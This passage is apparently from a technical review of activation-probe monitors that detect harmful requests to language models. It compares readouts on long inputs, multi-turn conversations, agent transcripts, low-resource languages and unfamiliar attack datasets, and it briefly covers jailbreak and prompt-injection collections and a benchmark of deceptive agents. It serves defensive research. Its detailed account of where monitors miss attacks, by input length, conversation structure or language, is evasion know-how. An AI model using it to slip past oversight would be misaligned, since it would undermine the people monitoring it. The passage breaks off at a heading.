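The training data included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short requests and 41 multi-turn attacks, as well as hard negatives with no separate published count. The researchers left long inputs out of the training data because of the cost. They also removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks from the test because the underlying requests appeared in the short training data. The published percentages fit a final test of about 231 long attacks, 259 multi-turn attacks and 61 harmless conversations, so each harmless conversation flagged by mistake would raise the false positive rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

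They set each probe's threshold by minimising 5 × FNR + 50 × FPR on short attacks and ordinary short requests. The formula also gives hard negatives a weight of 2, but the validation data contained none. They trained every probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. No long or multi-turn input affected the choice of threshold, so this is a demanding test of whether a monitor developed on short prompts also works on those inputs.

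| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, long inputs added to training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Windowed attention probe (the one selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
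| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
| Maximum throughout, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

On long inputs, the mean probe flags 0.87% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless prompts, so it barely distinguishes between them, as expected from dilution. The ordinary attention probe does somewhat better, catching 12% of long attacks with no false alarms. A lower threshold for long inputs might catch more, but error rates at one threshold don't show how many. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting causes false alarms on long inputs, but their own figures point to missed attacks instead.

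Adding long inputs to the training data cuts the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect these attacks, and the probe can extract it. The probe may have learned a larger gap between the weights of relevant and irrelevant tokens, as in the example above, but nobody has checked this.

Long inputs also cause trouble for monitors that have no readout, so not every miss in a long input comes from the way a probe combines its scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that the researchers prompted to classify the text directly, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones.

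### How the new readouts work

Including long inputs made training 22 times as expensive. A probe needs the activations of every token. If Gemini's activations had 4,096 numbers each, like those of Llama-3.1-8B, and every number took two bytes, a single million-token prompt would fill about 8 gigabytes of memory. The full set of activations didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' processors, so they had to keep moving data in and out during training. They therefore looked for a readout that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

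The attention probe and its new variants start in the same way:

1. Take each token's activation from a layer halfway through the model.
2. Pass it through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter list of numbers, y.
3. In each of several parallel units called heads (10 by default), compute a value v·y, which measures the evidence of harm in that token, and a weight exp(q·y).
4. Combine the values within each head, then add up the results from all heads.

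They differ only in how a head combines its values. An ordinary attention probe takes the weighted mean over the entire input. MultiMax, one of the new designs, ignores the weights and takes the highest value:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The windowed probe that the researchers selected combines both ideas. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the input, computes the attention-weighted mean inside each window, and keeps the highest result. For a window that ends at token t, with aⱼ for the weights and vⱼ for the values, the mean is

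m(t) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t

and the head's result is the largest m(t) in the input.

In the earlier example, a window entirely inside the harmful request contains ten tokens that each score +4. Its mean is +4 whether the rest of the input has 200 tokens or 900,000, so dilution no longer matters. The window also gives some protection against stray high scores, though how much depends on the probe's learned weights. If a single harmless token at +4 is surrounded by nine at −1, the mean is −0.5 when all ten count equally. But if that token has 403 times the weight of each neighbour, the window scores +3.9, almost as much as under a plain maximum.

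The moving-average probe in the table comes from earlier work at Anthropic. Its developers train it as an ordinary mean probe, and change the readout only afterwards. With sⱼ for the score of token j, it computes

Aⱼ = ½sⱼ + ½Aⱼ₋₁

and takes the highest value of A. The latest three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight, so this behaves much like a maximum over very short stretches of text.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for new designs. After about 2,500 candidates, it found a probe that uses both the highest and the lowest value in the input. This probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless inputs. Because the search used some long inputs to score its candidates, the result is weaker evidence that a design developed on short data will work on long inputs. By the study's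 overall error measure, the windowed probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of simulated repetitions, but beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%.

Windows seem to help only when input length changes between training and test. On public classification datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the windowed one 0.979, so a developer who only sees short inputs has no reason to switch.

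The long test also suits a windowed readout particularly well, because each attack is a short, complete request added to a large body of code, and a ten-token window can hold much of that request. No such window could capture a harmful purpose that only became clear from passages thousands of tokens apart. The harmless inputs also make the test easier, because they come from ordinary coding traffic. A security firm that pastes in long reports on past break-ins could see a false alarm rate far above 1.23%.

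Technical vocabulary causes false alarms in much shorter texts too. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trace these errors to readouts in which a few high-scoring tokens decide the outcome, for example when a biologist's ordinary question contains terms that also occur in requests about weapons. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Replace each token's score with the mean of the latest 16 scores.
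2. During training, score the whole exchange by the average of its eight highest windows instead of by the most suspicious one.
3. Add a penalty when the suspicious windows in a harmless example have very uneven scores.

At a 1% false positive rate, this raised the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes that score text as it arrives. But the windows can overlap, with one token in up to 16 of them, so a single extreme token can raise all eight. The averaging and the penalty must therefore provide most of the protection against such a token. The exchanges about weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the result doesn't establish that the method would work at 900,000. On general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, the method trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4%.

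### Low miss rates from flagging nearly everything

The 20-head maximum probe misses no long attacks, so it ranks among the best monitors if only misses count, but it also flags 82.14% of harmless long inputs. Flagging inputs at random at that rate would miss about 18% of attacks, so the probe does better than chance, but it raises too many false alarms for almost anyone to use.

One simple correction is to subtract the false positive rate from the share of attacks caught, so that random flagging scores zero and a perfect monitor scores 100 points. On long inputs, the 20-head maximum probe scores 18, the attention probe that switches to the maximum scores 56, and the windowed probe scores 96. This score treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which few operators would accept, but it prevents a monitor from scoring well just by flagging a lot.

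Some of the false alarms may still be fixable, because the highest token score tends to rise with input length even in harmless text. If harmless token scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 200 would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. A threshold that suits short inputs would then be too low for long ones.

A second set of results supports this explanation. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. For the attention probe that switches to the maximum, the share of long harmless inputs flagged fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, and the probe still missed only 2.16% of long attacks. But it missed 24.13% of short attacks, up from 8.35%. One threshold doesn't work well for both lengths here, so an operator would do better to set separate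 thresholds for short and long inputs. The comparison isn't exact, because the new weight may also have led the researchers to keep a probe trained from a different random start.

### Harm that no single message contains

A conversation of six short messages may have fewer than a thousand tokens, so dilution and accumulation need not be severe, but the harm may come from the combination of messages. A user might ask which booking software a hospital uses, then which versions of it have known weaknesses, then how to check which version a server is running. Someone responsible for the hospital's security could ask any of these questions. But if the user has also complained about being fired from that hospital, the questions together suggest that the user may be planning to attack its systems.

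*TRACE* (2026), a method for rating such conversations, has one level for conversations whose turns together show they are heading toward harm, even though a helpful answer to the current message would contain nothing harmful. The next level covers disguised requests, where a helpful answer would itself contain something harmful. Each label applies to the conversation up to a given point rather than to a single message, so developers must decide how early they want an alarm before they can count a monitor's misses.

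All the readouts above score tokens separately and then average the scores or pick the highest, so none compares one message with another. Such a probe can detect a harmful combination of messages only if the model has already combined their content in the activation of some later token. A language model can do this because each activation depends on all the text before it. But if the probe was trained on single messages, its training data may not have included activations like these.

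Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested this on three open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They used three automated methods that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. These methods target the model and not a probe. To separate the effect of the conversation's content from that of its length, the researchers presented the model with the text in four ways:

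- the full conversation up to the current turn;
- the current message alone;
- the original harmful request after several harmless filler turns;
- the full conversation pasted into a single message.

They then measured how well a linear direction in the activations separated harmful cases from harmless ones. Separation was best with the full conversation, and generally worse when they removed the history or merged the turns into one message. So the history carries information that the last message lacks, and the division into turns seems to matter too. Separation also improved from early turns to late ones.

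Directions computed from single requests were less reliable across the model's layers than directions from real multi-turn attacks. Adding filler turns to the single requests didn't remove this weakness, which suggests that developers can't imitate multi-turn training data by padding short prompts.

Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that late turns may be easier to classify simply because the user has become more explicit by then. A direction could also partly reflect the style of the attacks, because the same automated methods generated all the training conversations but produced attacks for the harmful goals and benign dialogues for the harmless ones. The test was also easy, with 50 harmful goals and 50 harmless ones such as asking why Napoleon invaded Russia. Directions from one attack method worked only moderately well on the others, as expected if they reflected features of that method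 as well as harm.

The Gemini results also suggest that conversations need a different remedy from long inputs. On long inputs, switching from the ordinary attention probe to the windowed one raised the share of attacks caught minus the false positive rate from 12 points to 96. On conversations, the same switch raised it only from 61 to 62. The windowed probe caught about 25 more of the 259 attacks, but it also flagged seven of the 61 harmless conversations instead of two. Most of the apparent improvement in detection could therefore come from flagging more conversations overall. With only 61 harmless conversations, the windowed probe's false positive rate of 11.48% is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 22%.

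Some of the difficulty seems to come from the task itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the conversations as text, missed 13.51% of the attacks and flagged 19.67% of the harmless conversations. The same subtraction gives it 67 points, only slightly more than the probes.

More multi-turn training data is an obvious thing to try. The 41 conversations in the training set made up 1.3% of the published total, and Kramár and colleagues don't report what happens with several hundred. Their attacks end in openly malicious requests, so a monitor could in principle catch them from the final message alone. Conversations that never become explicit would be harder to catch, and their miss rate may well be higher than the reported 26.25%.

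### Agent transcripts

AI agents use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, and their transcripts are long and have many steps. A monitor may run on the transcript before every action, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in such agents, uses the maximum readout for this purpose. It runs complete transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trains separate linear probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The highest token score becomes the score of the whole transcript. One deceptive sentence can therefore stand out in a long transcript, but the score can never fall as the agent keeps working, so a threshold that suits short tasks may be too low for long ones. The probes score only the text that the agent writes. Excluding tool output, which can make up most of a transcript,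 leaves fewer tokens that could cause a false alarm.

Gao's monitor predicts when a web agent will fail its task. It scored the agent before each browser action, producing 2,237 scores across 173 usable runs, or about 13 per run. False alarms also accumulate over this many scores. If each score had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 49% of safe runs would trigger at least one.

To control the rate per run, a developer has to set the threshold on whole runs, and scores from the same run don't count as separate evidence. Suppose the developer places the threshold at the highest score found in m independent safe runs. If a share α of all safe runs would exceed some level, the chance that none of the m runs does is (1 − α)ᵐ. For this chance to be at most δ, the developer needs

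m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Certifying a threshold at a 5% false positive rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent safe runs, and a 10% rate requires at least 29. Gao treated runs that shared a task template as one case and had only 23 safe cases for setting the threshold. The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but he could not certify a threshold at either rate, so the monitor raised no alarms.

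## New languages

A developer may train a probe on English text alone, although the model it monitors answers requests in dozens of languages. If the probe misses a harmful request in Swahili, its threshold may be wrong for Swahili, or the model's activations may not separate harmful from harmless Swahili requests. A few labelled examples can correct the threshold, but if the activations don't separate the requests, the developer may need a different model. Two studies from 2026 disagree about which problem is the main one, though their results conflict less than their titles suggest. Testing a probe trained on hard negatives in the languages where English-trained probes fail would settle the question, but neither study did this.

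### Lower scores in roughly the same order

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) first measured how often models refused requests in different languages. They sent harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages to three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with a share above 1%, such as English and French, and 78.9% in the seven with a share between 0.1% and 1%. In the six languages below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), they refused 43.9% on average, ranging from 28.8% for Qwen to 70.3% for Gemma.

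To test whether activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, the researchers built a probe by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, at the last token of the request. They pooled the ten best-resourced languages, so the probe isn't strictly English-trained. On unseen requests, its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in the worst. But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages than in the others.

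If every score in a language dropped by the same amount, a new threshold would repair the monitor. The real shift was probably uneven. If harmful scores fall further than harmless ones, the two groups also move closer together, and a new threshold can't undo that.

One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the classification. Later work credits the new threshold with recovering much of the lost refusal rate, but Aziz and colleagues did more than move a threshold:

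1. They reduced each activation to ten numbers, using directions from the ten well-resourced languages, and fitted a logistic classifier to those numbers.
2. They added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to the training data and set the threshold on the combined data.
3. While the model wrote its answer, they added the harmfulness direction to its activations if the classifier had flagged the request, and removed it otherwise.

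Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 10% to 12.7%. The third step changes the model's behaviour, which a monitor doesn't do, so the classifier's own miss rates are more useful for judging a monitor. The paper's breakdown of the harmful requests implies that the classifier missed about 15% for Qwen, 9% for Gemma and 32% for Llama. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 77% of the harmful requests that Qwen still failed to refuse, so a monitor can catch requests that the model lets through.

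This is good evidence that the activations contain some information about harm in these languages, which is all the paper's more careful passages claim. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would work. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 19% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate.

The harmless requests were also easy to classify. They came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, while the harmful ones came from lists of openly malicious requests. The researchers later tested harmful requests that native speakers had translated or written, but kept the Alpaca requests as the harmless half. In that test, the best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests) of 0.90 to 0.93.

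### When the harmless requests look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such a test can't show that the model still represents harm, because a probe could pass it by recognising the general style of a malicious request. They point out that a classifier given only the length of each prompt reaches an AUROC of 0.688 on data of this kind.

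Their alternative uses XSTest, a set of English prompts in which harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Prompt length alone scores only 0.534 on XSTest. They fitted a probe to the last-token activations of 200 harmful and 250 harmless English prompts, chose the layer that did best in English, and applied the probe unchanged to machine translations into nine languages. They did this once with easy data and once with XSTest, on Qwen2.5-7B and on Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model.

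| Language | Translation score (chrF) | AUROC, easy, Qwen | AUROC, hard, Qwen | AUROC, hard, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
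| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

With easy data, the probe transfers almost perfectly on Qwen. With hard data, it still does well in French and Spanish but does badly in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic, and results are very similar on the two models. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, the Qwen probe would catch 87% of harmful requests in French, 11% in Swahili and 2% in Amharic at a 1% false positive rate. These figures already use a separate threshold for each language, so moving the threshold wouldn't help. They overstate the practical loss, because the false positive rate is measured on hard negatives and most ordinary requests are easier.

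### Bad translations or too many tokens?

The collapse might come from the translator rather than the model. If "kill a person" loses its object in Amharic, a low score reflects the translation rather than a failure of the probe. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals using chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences and gives 100 for a perfect match. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all score about 68, yet the AUROC on Qwen drops by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

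They also computed a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together after removing the part of each that a third predicts. With chrF held constant, the correlation between a language's resource level and its drop in AUROC was 0.695 on Qwen and 0.709 on Aya. The published p-values of 0.038 and 0.032 are those of an ordinary correlation on nine points. Accounting for the control variable raises them to about 0.056 and 0.049, so the result is borderline.

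The larger problem is that a high chrF score doesn't show that a translation kept the prompt's label. The harmful and harmless versions may differ by one word, so a translation can keep nearly all the characters and still lose that word. Translating back into English can also hide an error. If the translator renders "kill time" with the Telugu word for killing a living thing, the phrase may be nonsense to a Telugu speaker and still come back as "kill time".

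In *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, Wang and Hu (2026) found such losses with a larger translator from the family that Balani and Panda used. They translated 710 pairs of short English sentences that differed only by a negation. In 113 pairs, both sentences had the same Swahili translation, compared with five pairs in Spanish and three in Hindi. Both translations passed a standard cross-language similarity check in 78 of the 113 pairs, although at least one had to be wrong. The sentences followed a rigid template, so the rate won't carry over directly to XSTest. Identical translations were also rare in Yoruba and Hausa, so the problem doesn't simply grow as a language's resources shrink.

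A rough calculation shows how many damaged prompts it would take to produce the whole collapse. Suppose the AUROC would be 0.99 with perfect translations, and that any comparison involving a damaged prompt is a coin toss. If a share m of prompts is damaged,

AUROC = 0.5 + 0.49 × (1 − m)²

The results then require m to be about 24% for Swahili, 23% for Telugu and 65% for Amharic. The first two values are high but conceivable for prompts that depend on a single word. Native speakers could settle the question by checking whether each prompt's label is still correct after translation.

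Translation can also make the test easier. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes homonyms, such as "coke" in a request to buy a can of coke. In a language that has different words for the drink and the drug, a correct translation removes the ambiguity and turns the hard negative into an easy one. Figures of speech are often mistranslated. In a check of 100 translated examples per language, *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023) reports errors in 13% of cases in French and 40% in Hindi. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.931 in Hindi, so such errors don't seem to be enough to cause a collapse.

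Balani and Panda's other possible explanation is the number of tokens. Tokenisers split text in rarely seen scripts into many small pieces. Qwen uses 8.19 tokens of Telugu for each word of the English original, but only 1.07 of Mandarin. Splitting text into more tokens might weaken the signal at the last token, the only one the probe reads. The correlation between tokens per word and the drop in AUROC was 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya. Once the analysis included both chrF and tokens per word, resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect on either model, but neither did tokens per word.

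Hindi doesn't fit the explanation. It takes slightly more tokens per word than Amharic on Qwen (5.34 against 5.16), but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. With only nine languages, statistical adjustment can't separate causes that tend to occur together. Balani and Panda based their resource levels on the translator's training data, so "resource level" may partly reflect translation errors that chrF doesn't detect. Repeating the test with a readout that uses every token would show whether the problem comes from reading only the last token.

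### What else changed between the easy and hard tests

Balani and Panda write that the easy and hard conditions differ only in how wording relates to meaning, but the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a list of malicious requests, in the easy condition and from XSTest in the hard one. They also trained a separate probe for each condition, and the two probes read different layers. On Qwen, the easy probe reads layer 13 of 28 and the hard probe reads layer 23. On Aya, they read layers 3 and 20 of 32. If activations for the same sentence in different languages are less similar in late layers, part of the drop comes from the layer rather than the hard negatives. Testing both probes on both datasets at every layer would separate these effects.

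The good results also call for caution because the foreign test prompts are translations of the probe's training prompts. With 450 examples and 3,584 numbers per activation, a linear probe can fit almost any labels by using accidental features of single prompts. A French translation whose activation lies close to that of its English original will then get the right score even if the probe has learned little about harm in general. This closeness may partly explain the near-perfect score in French, and its absence may partly explain the collapse in Swahili. The English scores don't have this problem, because they come from held-out prompts.

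Balani and Panda also misdescribe their data. They call the 200 XSTest prompts that they label harmful "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", but Röttger and colleagues, who created XSTest, describe 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, which they made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. If Balani and Panda's description were correct, both halves of their test would be harmless and the AUROC would not measure detection of harmful prompts. The counts and labels in the experiment match the original dataset, so the mistake is most likely only in the wording.

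Despite these problems, the main finding still shows that a probe that handles hard negatives in English and French may fail on them in Swahili, and that an easy test won't reveal the failure. The stronger claim that the model's representation of harm itself degrades doesn't follow, because Balani and Panda never trained probes in the target languages for comparison. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) includes that comparison for a different property, whether a model will answer correctly. English-trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.729 in nine other languages, and probes trained in each of those languages reached 0.758, so only about 0.03 of the shortfall came from the change of language.

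### A smaller signal or none

Translation errors are a less likely explanation for the results of Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, because native speakers corrected their prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remains in another language. If r is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, the retained share is

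100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

It was below 10% in nearly every combination of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

A probe can still work when the retained share is small. If the gap between two groups shrinks to a tenth and the spread within each group shrinks by the same factor, the AUROC stays the same and only the threshold needs to change. That would fit the account of Aziz and colleagues. But some of the shares are negative, such as −7.4% for Swahili in Mistral, another open model. In those cases, harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, and no threshold can correct the reversed order. The contrast between Llama and Mistral also suggests that a result for one model is weak evidence about the same language in another. Oppong and colleagues warn that splitting words into many tokens, especially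 in Amharic, may distort their measurements.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found weak separation even with easy negatives. She used the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. The score is 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. On Qwen2.5-14B it was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The score counts differences in all directions, including many unrelated to harm that a probe can ignore, so a probe can still have a high AUROC when the score is low.

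Her results on layers are more relevant to the dispute. She had extracted the English direction at layer 30. The Bashkir direction was most similar to it at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. A probe fixed at the best layer for English could therefore miss information at other layers.

A model's activations can still be useful in a language where the model performs poorly. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that on two datasets the accuracy of most models fell by as much as 45% to 90% in Bengali and Urdu, while the AUROC of detectors that read their activations fell by only about 5% to 10%. Those detectors look for false answers, so the result may not hold for monitors that look for harmful requests.

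### Choosing a repair

If only the threshold is wrong, the operator can set a separate one for each language. A handful of labelled examples may improve average accuracy, but meeting a strict limit on false positives takes more. By the formula for safe agent runs in the previous section, certifying a 1% false positive rate with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent harmless requests in each language. These should include requests that merely sound harmful, since the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts even in English.

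A mixed sample of traffic can't replace a sample for each language. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages, 46% of them in English. If a language made up 0.1% of such a pool, the monitor could flag half of the harmless messages in that language and raise the overall false-positive rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

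If the activations contain the information but the English probe doesn't detect it, the probe needs training data in the new language, preferably including hard negatives written by native speakers. Examples from one low-resource language may help with others. For Gemma, Aziz and colleagues found that examples from a different low-resource language worked almost as well as examples from the target language, with average F1 scores (a measure that combines missed requests and false alarms) of 0.908 and 0.912. For Llama the scores were 0.628 and 0.804, so developers have to test this for each model. Developers can also choose the probe's layer with other languages in mind. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) looks for layers where a sentence and its translation have more similar activations than two unrelated sentences do, and trains its classifier there.

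If probes trained in the target language also fail across layers and readouts, the model probably doesn't represent the distinction well enough. Training the probe on more examples then won't help much. The operator needs a model with better training or a better tokeniser for that language, or a separate monitor that translates the text first. Balani and Panda also suggest adding the English harmfulness direction to the activations. For a linear probe at the same layer, that would raise every score by the same amount and leave their order unchanged, so any benefit would have to appear in later layers.

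Aziz and colleagues show that new thresholds and a few local examples are worth trying first. Balani and Panda show that success on easy requests is no reason to stop there. Neither study provides good evidence that a better model is necessary. The language most likely to need one is Amharic, where the hard-negative AUROC is close to chance on both models.

These studies translated entire existing lists of requests into a fixed set of languages. They did not choose prompts or languages for their ability to fool the probe, so the misses are distribution-shift failures. The same Swahili text would produce an adversarial failure if a user had tried several languages and kept Swahili because it got past the monitor.

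## New domains and data sources

A monitor can fail on text in a language it was trained on if the text comes from a new source. One collection of malicious prompts may consist of blunt one-line requests, another of role-playing scripts, and a third of instructions hidden in emails. Probes often have an AUROC above 0.99 on new prompts from the collections in their training data, but do much worse on other collections. They usually recover when trained on examples from the new source, so most of the loss seems to come from learned shortcuts and misplaced thresholds. The prompts in this section's tests were not selected for their effect on the probe, so the misses are distribution-shift failures.

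### When the dataset gives away the label

Researchers often build a benchmark by combining datasets that each contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. For example, emails from the energy company Enron serve as harmless prompts, so a probe can label all of them correctly by detecting the layout of an email, without detecting anything about harm.

A classifier that recognises only which dataset a prompt came from would do well on the benchmark Fomin used to test his probes on unfamiliar datasets. The benchmark has 18 datasets, two of which he merged because they share a system prompt and a kind of attack. Of the resulting 17, six are entirely malicious, five are entirely harmless and six are mixed. Suppose the classifier gives each prompt a score equal to the malicious share of its dataset, so an Enron email scores 0 and a prompt from a dataset that is 40% malicious scores 0.4. Based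 on the published counts, its AUROC would be 0.974. On a benchmark without mixed datasets, it would be 1.

Ordinary cross-validation can't detect such a classifier. It divides the combined prompts at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin therefore used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, an established method that he was the first to apply to whole datasets of malicious prompts. It has four steps:

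1. Remove one dataset completely from the training data.
2. Train a probe on the other 16.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset left out.
4. Repeat this for each dataset, then compute one AUROC from all the scores together.

For a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. It fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B. On two smaller Qwen models, it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 on one and 0.829 on the other. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply 16.9.

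Six datasets came with their own test sets, so he could also compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when that whole dataset was left out of training. The two columns use different samples of prompts from each dataset.

| Dataset (Llama-3.1-8B) | Content | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
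| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The average hides large differences, even between datasets with similar content. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful help, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. *Latent Undertow* (2026), by Fomin and two colleagues, repeated the procedure with 29 datasets. Accuracy varied between left-out datasets with a standard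 deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 between the parts of an ordinary cross-validation. A single LODO average is therefore a poor predictor of how a probe will do on any particular new source.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can also be too easy if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin left out only AdvBench, the training data still included HarmBench, which produces similar activations. Removing both lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%.

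### Does a shortcut explain the gap?

Activations contain enough information for a probe to use a prompt's source dataset as a shortcut. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the original activations and 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, each meant to stand for one recognisable pattern. But a probe for malicious prompts doesn't necessarily use the information about the source dataset.

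To look for features that it does use, he compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset:

r = the smallest value of (weight with dataset i left out) / (weight with all datasets)

If r is near 1, the feature predicts harm whichever datasets are in the training data. If r is small or negative, the feature's weight depends on one particular dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, shortcuts made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. On Llama, the share of shortcuts rose from 14% to 56% as the cutoff increased from 0.3 to 0.7.

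When Fomin removed the 14 Llama features, the AUROC under LODO changed by only 0.1 points. He thinks that other features took over their role, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed, changing the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points:

- training a network whose features don't reveal the dataset (+0.4);
- removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets (−1.75);
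- giving small datasets more weight, in two versions (−1.0 and −0.5);
- balancing the kinds of attack (−0.8);
- balancing malicious and harmless prompts (0.0 or −0.1);
- setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero (+0.7).

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify datasets, is the most informative. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of malicious emails and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify datasets also carry some information about harm.

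Part of the gap may be closer to a threshold problem. Under LODO, a different probe scores each dataset, and one probe's scores may run higher than another's. Harmless prompts from one dataset can then outrank malicious prompts from another, even if each probe ranks prompts well on its own. This can't explain the whole gap, though. A single probe scores all the prompts within a dataset, yet the average AUROC within the mixed datasets was still only 0.867 with the autoencoder features on Llama.

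A limit of the representation is a less likely explanation. The Llama probe reached 94.5% accuracy on Jayavibhav once its training data included other examples from that dataset. Half of Jayavibhav is malicious, so recognising the dataset alone would give only about 50%. The activations evidently contain something that separates malicious from benign examples, though some of it may be specific to that dataset.

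### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

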